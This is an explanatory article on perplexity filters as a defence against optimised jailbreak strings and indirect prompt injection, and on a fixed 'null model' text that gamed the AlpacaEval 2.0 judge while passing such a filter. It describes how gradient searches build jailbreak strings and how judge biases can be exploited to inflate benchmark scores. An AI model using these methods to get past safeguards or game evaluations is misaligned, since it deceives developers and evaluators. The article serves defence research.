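# Perplexity filters against adversarial and low-quality text, and why structured responses pass them

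## Language-model scores, optimised attack strings and automated judges

A perplexity filter uses a language model to score how hard a text is to predict, and rejects the text if the score is too high. Researchers proposed the filter in 2023 as a defence against one kind of attack on chatbots, in which an automated search finds a string of characters that makes a model answer requests it would normally refuse. The filter catches these strings well because most of them look like gibberish, which language models predict badly.

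A year later the same rule failed on a very different text. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) wrote a fixed text formatted like an evaluation form and submitted it to an automated chatbot benchmark. The text answered none of the benchmark's questions, but it reached a length-corrected win rate of 76.8%, and a perplexity filter did not flag it. The two results raise the question of when the texts that are improbable under a language model are also the ones that are manipulated or worthless.

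### Tokens, surprisal and perplexity

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", which is likely to continue with "blue" or "clear" but not with "refrigerator".

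A chatbot uses these probabilities to write, but they can also be used to score existing text. A scoring model processes the text from left to right and assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The scoring model need not be the model that wrote the text or the model under attack. Much of the early work used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019.

The surprisal of a token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds about 0.69 nats. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the surprisals of a text's tokens add up to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the whole text.

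Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a page in the documentation of a widely used software library, defines it in this way, and so do Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, one of the two papers that first tested the measure against optimised attack strings:

PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

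Here x is the text, t is the number of tokens in it, and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the scoring model's probability for token i given the tokens before it. The sum runs over all t tokens, and dividing by t keeps a long text from scoring high merely because it is long.

Suppose that a text has four tokens, and that the scoring model gave them the following probabilities.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (nats) |
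|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Third | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| Fourth | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The surprisals sum to 8.99 and average 2.25, so the perplexity, which is the exponential of the average, is about 9.5. Predicting a token was, on average, about as uncertain as guessing the roll of a fair die with nine or ten sides. The fourth token supplies just over half of the total surprisal. If its probability had been 0.5 instead of 0.01, the perplexity would have been about 3.6. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, when the model gives every token a probability of 1, and there is no upper limit.

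### Optimised strings

An optimised string is a sequence of tokens that an automated search has selected because it changes a model's behaviour in a chosen way. In research from 2023, the aim was usually a jailbreak, in which a model trained to refuse a harmful request complies when the attacker attaches the string. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, considered these attacks especially troublesome because finding them takes no human ingenuity. Strings found using openly available models also worked on commercial ones such as ChatGPT.

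The search tends to end in gibberish because it ranks candidates by their effect on the model, without regard to readability. People might plausibly write only a tiny fraction of all possible sequences, so the sequence with the strongest effect will usually lie outside that fraction. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a missing term: the usual search looks for a prompt that makes the desired answer probable, but ignores how probable the prompt itself is as a piece of language. In experiments on 371 question-and-answer pairs, a search of this kind often found prompts that made the target answer more probable than the original human question did, but these prompts were markedly less fluent.

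The omitted term is directly related to perplexity. The negative logarithm of a prompt's probability is its total surprisal, and perplexity is computed from the average surprisal per token. A perplexity filter therefore measures a property that an unconstrained search does not optimise.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, compared optimised prompts with natural prompts that had a similar effect on the same model. Both kinds depended heavily on nouns and punctuation, but the optimised prompts contained more tokens that are rare in the training data and used the vocabulary more evenly. On a scale where 1 means that every token occurs equally often, optimised prompts for the open research model Pythia scored 0.93 and natural ones 0.80. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, could remove a small but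 consistent share of the tokens, which may have no function. They think these tokens are probably there only because the search fixes the string's length in advance.

Language models assign low probabilities to rare tokens in an order that nobody would write, so such text has very high perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas used published code to generate more than 1,400 attack prompts and scored them with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and all those they counted as real attacks were above 200. Perplexity filters were designed to catch this kind of text, whether they compare the perplexity of the whole text with a threshold or check short windows one at a time. However, Jain and colleagues wrote only that unconstrained attacks "typically" produce gibberish. The filter relies on this tendency, but an attack does not have to be gibberish to count as an attack.

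### Judge models and AlpacaEval 2.0

The text that later passed the filter came from a different setting, the automated comparison of chatbots. Open-ended requests, such as for a cover letter, have no answer key, so the website Chatbot Arena asks large numbers of volunteers which of two anonymous models' responses they prefer. According to Zheng and colleagues, a new model typically needs weeks or months to collect enough votes there. Many developers therefore use a judge model, a language model that scores or compares the responses of other models.

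A judge can rate responses one at a time, rank a whole list, or choose between two. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) calls the last of these pairwise judging. The judge receives a single block of text containing the user's instruction, the two responses, each with a short label, and a request to name the label of the better one. The responses therefore reach the judge through the same channel as the instructions for assessing them. The verdict is a next-token prediction, and the probabilities of the two labels show how strongly the judge favours either response.

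AlpacaEval 2.0 is a benchmark of this type. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes its fixed set of 805 instructions, chosen to represent what users typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot. The evaluated model answers every instruction, and the judge compares each response with a reference model's, in random order, and returns the probability that the evaluated model's response is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage. A model given 0.9 on one instruction and 0.3 on another would have a win rate of 60% over the two. The reference model scores 50% against itself by construction. In the standard set-up, GPT-4-1106-Preview, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, is both the reference and the judge.

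Prompting could easily change the plain win rate. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4-1106-Preview to be as concise as possible, its win rate against its own standard responses was 22.9%. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it was 64.3%. They corrected for length with a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length between the two responses and the instruction's difficulty. Setting the length difference to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how the model would have done with responses as long as the reference's. Under the same two prompts, this score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking of models from 0.94 to 0.98.

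The incentive to game such a benchmark is mostly commercial. Zheng and colleagues point out that a high win rate brings publicity to a newly released model, and changing a model's style costs far less than building a better one. Some models may already have benefited from this, intentionally or not. Those that lost most rank under length control were openly released models trained on human preferences, which Dubois and colleagues consider consistent with exploitation of the judge's bias towards longer answers. The extreme case is a null model, a program that returns the same text whatever the question. Human judges would give it no wins, so any wins it gets from an automated judge reflect a weakness in that judge.

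Earlier studies collected in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judge models favour their own outputs, longer responses and whichever response comes first. Their verdicts are also somewhat unstable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated identical comparisons 50 times on 29 tasks and found that an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority, though the pairs were deliberately close in quality. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) measured a flip rate of 5.3% on AlpacaEval 2 under settings meant to remove randomness, and the order of the models barely changed. Instability on this scale could blur the ranking of two similar chatbots, but it could hardly lift a text that answers nothing to 76.8%, which points to a systematic error in the judge.

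Researchers still use AlpacaEval 2.0, but increasingly in modified form. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) still reports results with the original judge, GPT-4-1106-Preview. Ayyagari used newer Gemini and Claude models as judges but kept the old reference, and *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) uses GPT-4.1-mini for its AlpacaEval comparisons. OpenAI has retired the original judge, so the 2024 test can no longer be repeated exactly through its ordinary service. Its *Deprecations* page lists the shutdown under both March 26 and October 23, 2026.

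### False positives and misses

The false-positive rate of a perplexity filter, or any other detector of manipulated text, is the share of ordinary texts that it flags. The miss rate, which many papers call the false-negative rate, is the share of manipulated texts that it fails to flag. Lowering the threshold generally reduces misses but increases false positives.

A given false-positive rate matters more when manipulation is rarer. Jain and colleagues found that their filters flagged about one in ten ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval. They judged that this was too many legitimate requests for a service to drop. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 incoming prompts are attacks, and that a filter catches all of them but also flags a tenth of the rest. Of its 1,090 alarms, 990 would concern innocent users.

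A miss rate means little without a description of the manipulated texts used to measure it. Alon and Kamfonas trained a detector on two features, perplexity and length in tokens. On their test data, it missed 4 of 359 machine-generated attacks (about 1%) but all 23 jailbreak prompts that people had written in readable language.

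## What perplexity measures and what it does not

Perplexity measures only how predictable a text is to a particular language model. People use it as a stand-in for fluency, quality, truth, relevance and honest intent, but it tracks fluency fairly well and the others loosely or not at all. For example, the 23 jailbreaks that Alon and Kamfonas's detector missed were readable text written for a harmful purpose, which perplexity does not measure.

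### Fluency, quality and truth

Disfluent writing usually scores high, but fluent writing can too when it contains names and unusual words. A 20-token sentence with an average surprisal of 2.5 nats per token has a perplexity of about 12. If a rare surname takes up three of those tokens, at 10 nats each, the perplexity rises to about 38, although the sentence is just as well written. In a 200-token text, the same surname would raise the perplexity only to about 14.

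*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports a handful of continuations scored with OLMo2-13B, an openly released model. The one with the highest perplexity was a well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" to describe a sound. An unexpected word raises perplexity most in short texts, which offer little context for predicting it. Correct code can also score high. Alon and Kamfonas found raised perplexity in short prompts that contained program code, mathematical expressions, misspellings or words from other languages. Some ordinary prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks.

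Perplexity tracks quality less closely than it tracks fluency. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025), a study of systems that send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one, compared the perplexity of the two models' responses. The difference was within the margin of error, even though one model was much stronger. A few valid responses had very high perplexity, including one that scored 166 on a prompt for proofs in the form of short rhyming poems. The study concludes that perplexity measures how natural a text is and is poorly suited to ranking natural texts by quality.

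A fluent but false statement can have low perplexity. The claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon is false, but people have repeated it so often that a language model may predict it more easily than a correct statement about an obscure subject. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so a single token that makes a long text wrong may have little effect on the score.

In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied how language models copy strings of 0s and 1s. They proved that if a model from a broad class copies some very long string correctly and with near-certainty, there must be another string that it copies wrongly, even though the correct copy of that second string has an average surprisal close to zero. They tested this on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, with one string made only of 0s and another that ended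 in a single 1. As the strings grew longer, the probability of the final 1 fell sharply, while the average surprisals of the two strings moved closer together. The results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted a line break too early. The proof concerns copying, not factual claims, but the same arithmetic applies to a wrong date in a long biography.

### The scoring model and the text shown first

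A perplexity of 50 means little unless we know which model computed it, because models differ in their training data and in how they divide text into tokens. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) scored the same set of responses with models from four families. Responses from the scoring model's own family had an average log-probability of −0.69 per token, or a perplexity of about 2, compared with −1.38, or a perplexity of about 4, for responses from other families.

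The score also depends on any context the scoring model is given before the text. Alon and Kamfonas found that one-word messages such as "continue", "yes" and "thanks" had no usable perplexity, probably because their calculation needs at least one earlier token to predict from. The messages made sense in the conversations they came from.

A perplexity filter that scores a response alone does not measure relevance, because the calculation leaves out the instruction. A clear explanation of how to change a bicycle tyre gets the same score whether the user asked about tyres or wine stains. A null model's fixed text therefore has the same perplexity for every AlpacaEval instruction.

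Placing the instruction in front of the response would help only in part. The first words about tyres would probably be hard to predict after a question about wine. But after a few sentences, the response itself makes the rest predictable, and perplexity averages over the whole response, which dilutes the effect of the opening words.

Perplexity does not measure the writer's intent, because intent is not a property of the text. Alon and Kamfonas labelled prompts by what the writer was trying to do, whether or not it would have worked, and their 79 human-written jailbreaks had perplexities in the same range as ordinary prompts. A filter can also flag text written with honest intentions, such as a bug report in which a security engineer quotes an optimised string, because the string has a very high perplexity.

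### Repetitive text

Low-quality text can have very high or very low perplexity. The search that Alon and Kamfonas used starts with a harmful request followed by 20 exclamation marks separated by spaces, then replaces the marks with more effective tokens. Some prompts in their data still had the original marks, and these had a perplexity below 18, far lower than any of the real attacks. Alon and Kamfonas set these prompts aside because they did not jailbreak the model. A row of exclamation marks is low-quality text, but its perplexity is low because each mark is easy to predict from the ones before it.

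Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, documented the same effect in model-written text. They had a large version of GPT-2 continue 5,000 passages from web pages, using several methods of choosing tokens, and scored the results with the same model. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, and beam search looks for the most probable sequence. Pure sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total.

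| Source of the text | Perplexity | Share stuck in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search (16 candidates) | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Top-k sampling (k = 40) | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Nucleus sampling (total of 0.95) | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Methods that selected high-probability text reached perplexities far below that of human writing by getting stuck in loops. A text counted as stuck if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Pure sampling had higher perplexity than human writing and often produced incoherent text.

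The loops reinforce themselves because a phrase becomes more probable each time it is repeated. Holtzman and colleagues found this for most phrases they tested, even random ones. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that a single earlier occurrence of a sentence made its words more probable in over 90% of cases. Models also predict more repetition than people write. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), 62% of a model's next-word predictions had already appeared in the preceding 128 words, compared with 49% of the words people had actually written. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that good prose regularly includes words that are hard to predict because people avoid stating the obvious.

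Newer models still give repetitive text low perplexity. In the 2026 test with OLMo2-13B, the two continuations with the lowest perplexity were one made up of repetitions and a very simple sentence. A filter with only an upper threshold therefore can't reject repetitive text without also rejecting nearly everything else.

### Filtering training data

People who assemble training data for language models ran into these problems before anyone used perplexity against attacks. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for extracting usable text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For each of 48 languages, the researchers trained a simple language model on Wikipedia and used it to sort web pages into three equal groups by perplexity. Word representations trained on the English group with the lowest perplexity scored 77.9% on a word-analogy test, compared with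 62.0% for those trained on the group with the highest.

Wenzek and colleagues called perplexity a relatively good proxy for quality, but they did not use it to delete any text. Their score measured how closely text resembled Wikipedia. Conversational blog comments and jargon-heavy specialist forums landed in the worst group because their vocabulary was unlike Wikipedia's. The researchers also had to set separate thresholds for each language because the score distributions differed. They suspected the cause was the much smaller size of some Wikipedias rather than a shortage of good writing in some languages.

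In a later paper, *When Less is More* (2023), Marion, Wang and colleagues trained small models on text from the lowest, middle or highest part of the perplexity range, and the middle worked best. Training on only the middle half of the data improved predictions on unseen web text by about 1% over training on all of it. They had already removed repetitive pages, so repetition alone cannot explain why the most predictable text was less useful.

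In *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) still described perplexity as the best-performing filter of its kind, but they criticised it for requiring too much computation and being unreliable on unfamiliar or repetitive noise. Their alternative uses only how common a document's tokens are and how much that varies within the document. Models trained on the data it selected did better on average over 20 benchmarks. It filtered 6 billion tokens in a quarter of an hour, while the perplexity filter needed 216 hours of GPU time.

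Perplexity filters remain in use, with adjustments for their known errors:

- *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project that generates training text in Indian languages, uses perplexity as a check on fluency. Its developers raised the threshold by hand for languages in which the filter was rejecting good text.
- *SynthCoder* (2025), a system for code completion, discards both the lowest and the highest 5% of its examples. The reasoning is that the model already knows the most predictable code, and that the least predictable code contains more errors.

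The value of strict filtering is now in dispute. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared loosely and strictly filtered web data and found that models were surprisingly resilient to low-quality text during training. This is a reason to doubt that a document's score reliably predicts the harm it would do.

### Detecting machine-written text

Unlike attack filters, detectors of machine-written text treat low perplexity as the warning sign. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a comparison of many detectors, includes five that rely on perplexity under GPT-2 or the similar GPT-Neo models. All five invert the score because text from modern chatbots is easier for these models to predict than human writing. The study attributes this to overlap in training data. Results from Holtzman and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that common ways of choosing tokens avoid improbable ones.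 In their table, perplexity relative to human writing was little more than half for text from top-k sampling but nearly double for text from pure sampling, so a simple low-perplexity rule would have caught the top-k text and missed the rest.

Researchers are looking for more informative ways to use perplexity. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) uses perplexity under shuffling of the text, on the premise that shuffling affects human and machine writing differently. But with GPT-2 as the scoring model, one measure separated the two kinds of writing in opposite directions for abstracts and books.

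An attack filter could therefore pass a chatbot response that a detector of machine writing flags. Both would be working correctly, because they test for different departures from ordinary human text.

### Judges that prefer predictable text

If judge models favour predictable text, a filter that removes only unpredictable text will not correct that bias. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found evidence of such a preference while studying why judges favour their own responses. They used Chatbot Arena conversations in which people had chosen between two responses. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one.

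To look for a cause of self-preference, Wataoka and colleagues computed the perplexity of both responses under each judge model, given the user's prompt. They then grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity and compared the judge's choices with people's choices. Most of the six open models tended to choose the more predictable response, and four of them did so more strongly than people did. For most judges, it made little difference whether they had written one of the responses. The researchers concluded that self-preference is largely a preference for familiar text, since models can easily predict their own writing.

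Several later studies support a weaker version of this claim. Awuni and colleagues collected 9,312 judgments from four model families, with no model judging its own responses. Judges still favored responses from their own family. Controlling for how probable each response was under the judge reduced the estimated family effect by 61% but did not eliminate it. Awuni and colleagues caution that this statistical association does not establish a cause. They also measured probability only on the first 400 characters of each response.

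Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured self-preference while holding perplexity roughly constant. They took outputs that had failed a stated requirement and calculated the ratio of how often a judge wrongly passed its own to how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 would mean no self-preference. Among the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable, the ratio was 1.48 on a programming benchmark, 1.03 on a medical one and 0.94 on a test of following instructions. Familiarity therefore does not seem to explain the programming result, although perplexity can still vary a good deal within that quarter.

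*Fairness or Fluency?* tested the idea across languages and found only a modest correlation (about −0.3 to −0.4) between a judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity. At equal perplexity, the judge still tended to favour English answers over Chinese ones.

Findings also differ on how much self-preference there is to explain. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge in a medical evaluation ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no general self-preference among eight judges after controlling for quality and each judge's strictness. But the models in that experiment chose sentences from a prepared list instead of writing their own, so their answers had no personal style that a judge could find familiar.

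*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 choices between human-written and model-written descriptions. Models showed no detectable extra preference for their own writing, but they shared a strong preference for model-written text in general. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones at least 77% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. This would fit a preference for predictable text, since models are trained on much of the same material, but Żatuchin did not measure perplexity.

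Predictability is probably part of what judges reward, at least when the judges are open models. Its role in GPT-4's judgments is unknown because Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain the probabilities needed to compute perplexity under GPT-4, which showed the strongest self-preference in their study.

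## How the windowed filter works and what it catches

The plain perplexity filter scores a whole text at once. In 2023, Jain and colleagues tested it alongside a windowed version, which flags a text if any short stretch of it is too unpredictable. The windowed version is most useful when an attacker puts a short optimised string inside a long ordinary text.

### The rule

The windowed filter works in four steps:

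1. A scoring model processes the text from left to right and gives every token a surprisal.
2. The filter divides the text into windows with a fixed number of tokens and averages the surprisals in each window.
3. It takes the highest of these averages.
4. It converts this average into a perplexity and flags the text if the perplexity is above the threshold.

With w tokens in a window and a threshold T, the filter flags a text if

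max over all windows of exp[ (1/w) · Σ sᵢ ] > T

Here sᵢ is the surprisal of token i, and the sum runs over the tokens in one window. Jain and colleagues left out the exponential and set their threshold on the average surprisal, which leads to the same decisions because a higher average always means a higher perplexity. The rule becomes the plain filter when the window is as long as the text, and a search for the most surprising token when the window is one token long.

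The scoring model runs only once, and each token's surprisal depends on all the text before it, including text outside the window. The windows add only a little arithmetic, so the computing time depends almost entirely on the scoring model. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, point out that a filter may need no extra computation if it reuses probabilities that the chatbot computes anyway. A separate scoring model adds a delay. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* reports that a perplexity filter in the company's NeMo Guardrails software, which uses GPT-2-large, adds an average of 115 milliseconds on a graphics processor and about two seconds without one.

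### Why windows help

Suppose a 100-token text has 90 tokens of ordinary prose with a surprisal of 3 nats each and 10 consecutive tokens of gibberish with a surprisal of 9 nats each. The perplexity depends heavily on which tokens the filter averages over.

| Tokens included in the average | Average surprisal (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose only | 3.0 | 20 |
| The whole text | 3.6 | 37 |
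| A 32-token window that contains all the gibberish | 4.9 | 131 |
| A 10-token window that contains only the gibberish | 9.0 | 8,100 |

A whole-text perplexity of 37 would not stand out, since plenty of ordinary prompts score higher. If the text were 1,000 tokens long, the same ten tokens would raise its perplexity only from 20 to about 21. The perplexities of the two windows would not change, because they do not depend on how much ordinary text lies outside them.

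Each gibberish token in this example adds 6 nats to the total, which the filter divides by the number of tokens. Ten gibberish tokens therefore multiply the perplexity of a stretch of n tokens by exp(60/n), which is about 1.8 for a 100-token stretch and about 400 for a ten-token stretch.

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) tested whether windows still help when the perplexity of the whole text is uninformative. It compared 1,012 attack prompts, many of them optimised to remain readable, with 1,012 ordinary prompts chosen to have similar perplexities. In random pairs of one attack and one ordinary prompt, the attack had the higher whole-text perplexity only about half the time. With the best window length for each of six models, the attack had the higher windowed score 77% to 91% of the time. The attack prompts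 evidently contained local peaks that disappeared in the overall average.

### Choosing the window length

A long window dilutes a short string, though less than averaging over the whole text does. A short window avoids this but has other drawbacks.

Ordinary texts also contain short unpredictable stretches. The rare surname in the earlier example, three tokens at 10 nats each, hardly affected the perplexity of a 200-token text. But a 10-token window that contains it has a perplexity of about 116, and a 5-token window about 1,100. The threshold therefore has to be much higher for short windows than for whole texts.

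The filter can also miss a string that straddles the boundary between two windows. If five of the ten gibberish tokens fall in one 10-token window and five in the next, both windows average 6 nats, and the highest perplexity is about 400 instead of 8,100. Overlapping windows that start at every token solve this because one of them always contains the whole string, but they also give the filter more chances to flag ordinary text.

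Alshaalan and Rodrigues recorded where in a prompt the filter raised an alarm for LLaMA-2-7B, one of the models they tested. With non-overlapping windows of 5 to 20 tokens, 23% to 38% of the alarms involved a window that straddled the start of the optimised string. The filter did flag these prompts, but such a window is a poor guide to where the string begins.

The best length also depends on the attack and the model:

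- Jain and colleagues tried several window lengths on strings of 5, 10 and 20 tokens, and a window of 10 worked best on average.
- In the tests by Alshaalan and Rodrigues, the best length was one token for two models, 10 for three and 15 for one. Windows of 20 tokens consistently did worse because they took in too much ordinary text.
- Shi and colleagues got their best results with windows of 20 tokens, when they looked for attacks hidden in emails.

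Zheng and colleagues later used 32-token windows on benchmark responses. None of these lengths suits every purpose, because the defender does not know in advance how long the attacker's string will be.

Long texts are more likely to be flagged by mistake, because the filter flags a text if any one window exceeds the threshold. If an ordinary 10-token window has a 0.1% chance of exceeding it and windows are independent, a 100-token text, with ten windows, has about a 1% chance of a false alarm, and a 2,000-token text, with 200 windows, has about an 18% chance. Real windows are not independent, since a text with one unusual passage often has several, so the true figure for long texts would usually be lower. But a threshold that suits short prompts will still flag too many long documents.

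Detecting watermarks, the hidden statistical marks that identify machine-written text, involves the same problem. *WaterSeeker* (2024) searches long documents for watermarked passages and allows a false-alarm rate of one in a million per window. Because the windows overlap, the rate for a whole document is hard to calculate, so the paper estimates it by simulation.

The scoring model can also limit text length, as GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens at a time. In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used a windowed filter that scored only the first 1,024 tokens of each text, and 457 of their 1,152 attack texts reached that limit. The filter would have missed any string placed after that point. They recommend that a deployed filter score long texts in overlapping segments.

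### Setting the threshold

One way to set the threshold is to measure the perplexity of texts the filter should pass and use the highest value. Jain and colleagues did this with the harmful requests in AdvBench, with no optimised string attached. For the windowed filter, they used the highest perplexity of any window in any request, so the filter flags none of those requests.

This method needs no examples of attacks, but the threshold depends on a single text, the one with the highest perplexity. One request that happened to contain a random password could push the threshold above the perplexity of real attacks, and adding more texts to the collection can't lower it. The false-positive rate on new texts also depends on the size of the collection rather than on a deliberate choice. If a new text comes from the same source as the n texts in the collection, the chance that its perplexity exceeds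 their maximum is 1/(n + 1), or 1% for 99 texts.

Alternatively, the defender can choose an acceptable false-positive rate first, then score many ordinary texts and set the threshold so that, say, 1% of them exceed it. One odd text then has little effect on the threshold. Very low rates require a large collection, however. At a rate of 0.1%, only one text in a thousand exceeds the threshold, so its exact value still depends partly on which texts happened to be sampled.

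Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind set their thresholds this way when defending Gemini against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model retrieves, such as an email. Some of the attacks came from a search that produced gibberish. The plain filter caught 75% of these attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash without flagging any ordinary email. With 20-token windows, it caught 81%, still with no false positives, and 90.5% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The filter did not perform well against attacks written in readable language.

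A third option is to set the threshold from known attacks. NVIDIA's filter computes perplexity for the beginning and the end of any input longer than 20 words, since attackers usually attach optimised strings there. NVIDIA generated 50 such attacks and set the default threshold at 1,845.65, the second-lowest perplexity among them. According to the documentation, this setting catches 49 of the 50, but that follows from how NVIDIA chose the threshold and does not show how well the filter would catch new attacks. The false-positive rate of 0.04% is more informative because it comes from a separate set of ordinary prompts.

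All these methods assume that future texts will resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Yu and colleagues saw how much this matters when they applied the windowed filter to product listings. Online shops have begun to use language models to rank products, and some sellers add text to their listings to influence the ranking. Yu and colleagues used GPT-2 with 10-token windows and a threshold of 20,000, which they chose together with the thresholds of two other detectors so that all three combined would flag at most 1% of honest texts.

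Yu and colleagues then used the same threshold on 1,776 strings that other researchers had optimised to promote products. It caught 22% of the strings and flagged 0.23% of the honest descriptions from the same source. A threshold of about 8,757 would have flagged 1% of the honest descriptions and caught between 23% and 63% of the strings, depending on which model those researchers had used to make them. The difference is partly because the first threshold was higher than necessary. Yu and colleagues had chosen it using data that contained no optimised strings, so nothing in the procedure favoured a lower value.

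Their figures also show how unpredictable ordinary text can be over a short stretch. The aligned window in the example above had a perplexity of 8,100, below both of these thresholds. Roughly one in a hundred honest product descriptions contained a 10-token window that was at least as hard for GPT-2 to predict as that gibberish.

### The first tests on optimised strings

Jain and colleagues tested both filters on five openly available chatbots with six or seven billion parameters. They generated attacks with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search method that other researchers had published earlier in 2023. GCG repeatedly replaces tokens in a string to make the model more likely to begin a compliant answer. Jain and colleagues attached the resulting 20-token strings to harmful requests from AdvBench. Each chatbot served as its own scoring model, and the windowed filter used non-overlapping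 windows of 10 tokens.

The windowed filter caught every attack on every model. The plain filter missed 1% of attacks on ChatGLM-6B and none on the other models. Both filters made more mistakes on ordinary prompts from AlpacaEval, flagging some of them.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded with no filter | Ordinary prompts flagged by the plain filter | Ordinary prompts flagged by the windowed filter |
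|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 70% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 4% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-7B-Chat | 12% | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 52% | 6.3% | 8.9% |

These results are a weak test of the advantage of windows, because the plain filter had almost no misses that windows could have prevented. AdvBench requests are short, so a 20-token string made up a large part of each prompt, and the ordinary text could not lower the prompt's perplexity much. The windowed filter flagged more ordinary prompts than the plain filter on average, mainly because of Vicuna and Guanaco. It flagged fewer on two of the models, which is possible because each filter had its own threshold.

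The false-positive rates are much too high to be explained by chance. AdvBench contains well over a hundred requests, so if AlpacaEval prompts resembled them, the filters should have flagged fewer than 1%. A rate of 8.9% would be expected from setting the threshold on only about ten requests. The rates are probably this high because AdvBench requests are mostly single English sentences, similar in form, while AlpacaEval prompts are far more varied. A threshold set on ordinary chatbot traffic would probably have produced fewer false positives but might also have let through more attacks.

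Jain and colleagues thought the filter could still be useful if a service passed flagged prompts on to other defences or used them to help identify malicious users. For example, another model can paraphrase a flagged prompt, which usually destroys an optimised string but keeps the meaning of an ordinary request. A user whose prompt is wrongly flagged then still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one.

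Jain and colleagues also tried making the search favour predictable strings, but the attacks generally stopped working before they could reliably pass the windowed filter. This was an early result for one search method, and they warned that better methods might change it.

### Adding length to perplexity

Alon and Kamfonas studied a wider range of ordinary prompts in the same year. They generated their 1,407 attack prompts by running GCG on Vicuna-7B for 67 harmful requests, which took 50 hours on one graphics processor. They also used the 79 human-written jailbreaks and about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven collections, including conversations with GPT-4, reading-comprehension questions, reasoning problems and requests about Python code. They used GPT-2 to score each prompt as a whole, without windows.

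A threshold on perplexity alone worked only moderately well, because some ordinary prompts scored as high as the attacks. But most of these ordinary prompts were very short, whereas a GCG attack is a complete request followed by a long string. So Alon and Kamfonas gave their classifier the prompt's length as well as its perplexity. The classifier, a LightGBM model that combines many small decision trees, could learn, for example, that high perplexity is suspicious in a prompt of 50 tokens but not in a prompt of three.

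They compared the methods by F2 score, which combines misses and false alarms into one number and gives more weight to misses. If a detector correctly flags h attacks, misses m attacks and raises f false alarms, the score is

F2 = 5h / (5h + 4m + f)

A perfect detector scores 100%, and one miss lowers the score as much as four false alarms.

| Detector | F2 score, all attacks | F2 score without human-written attacks |
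|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
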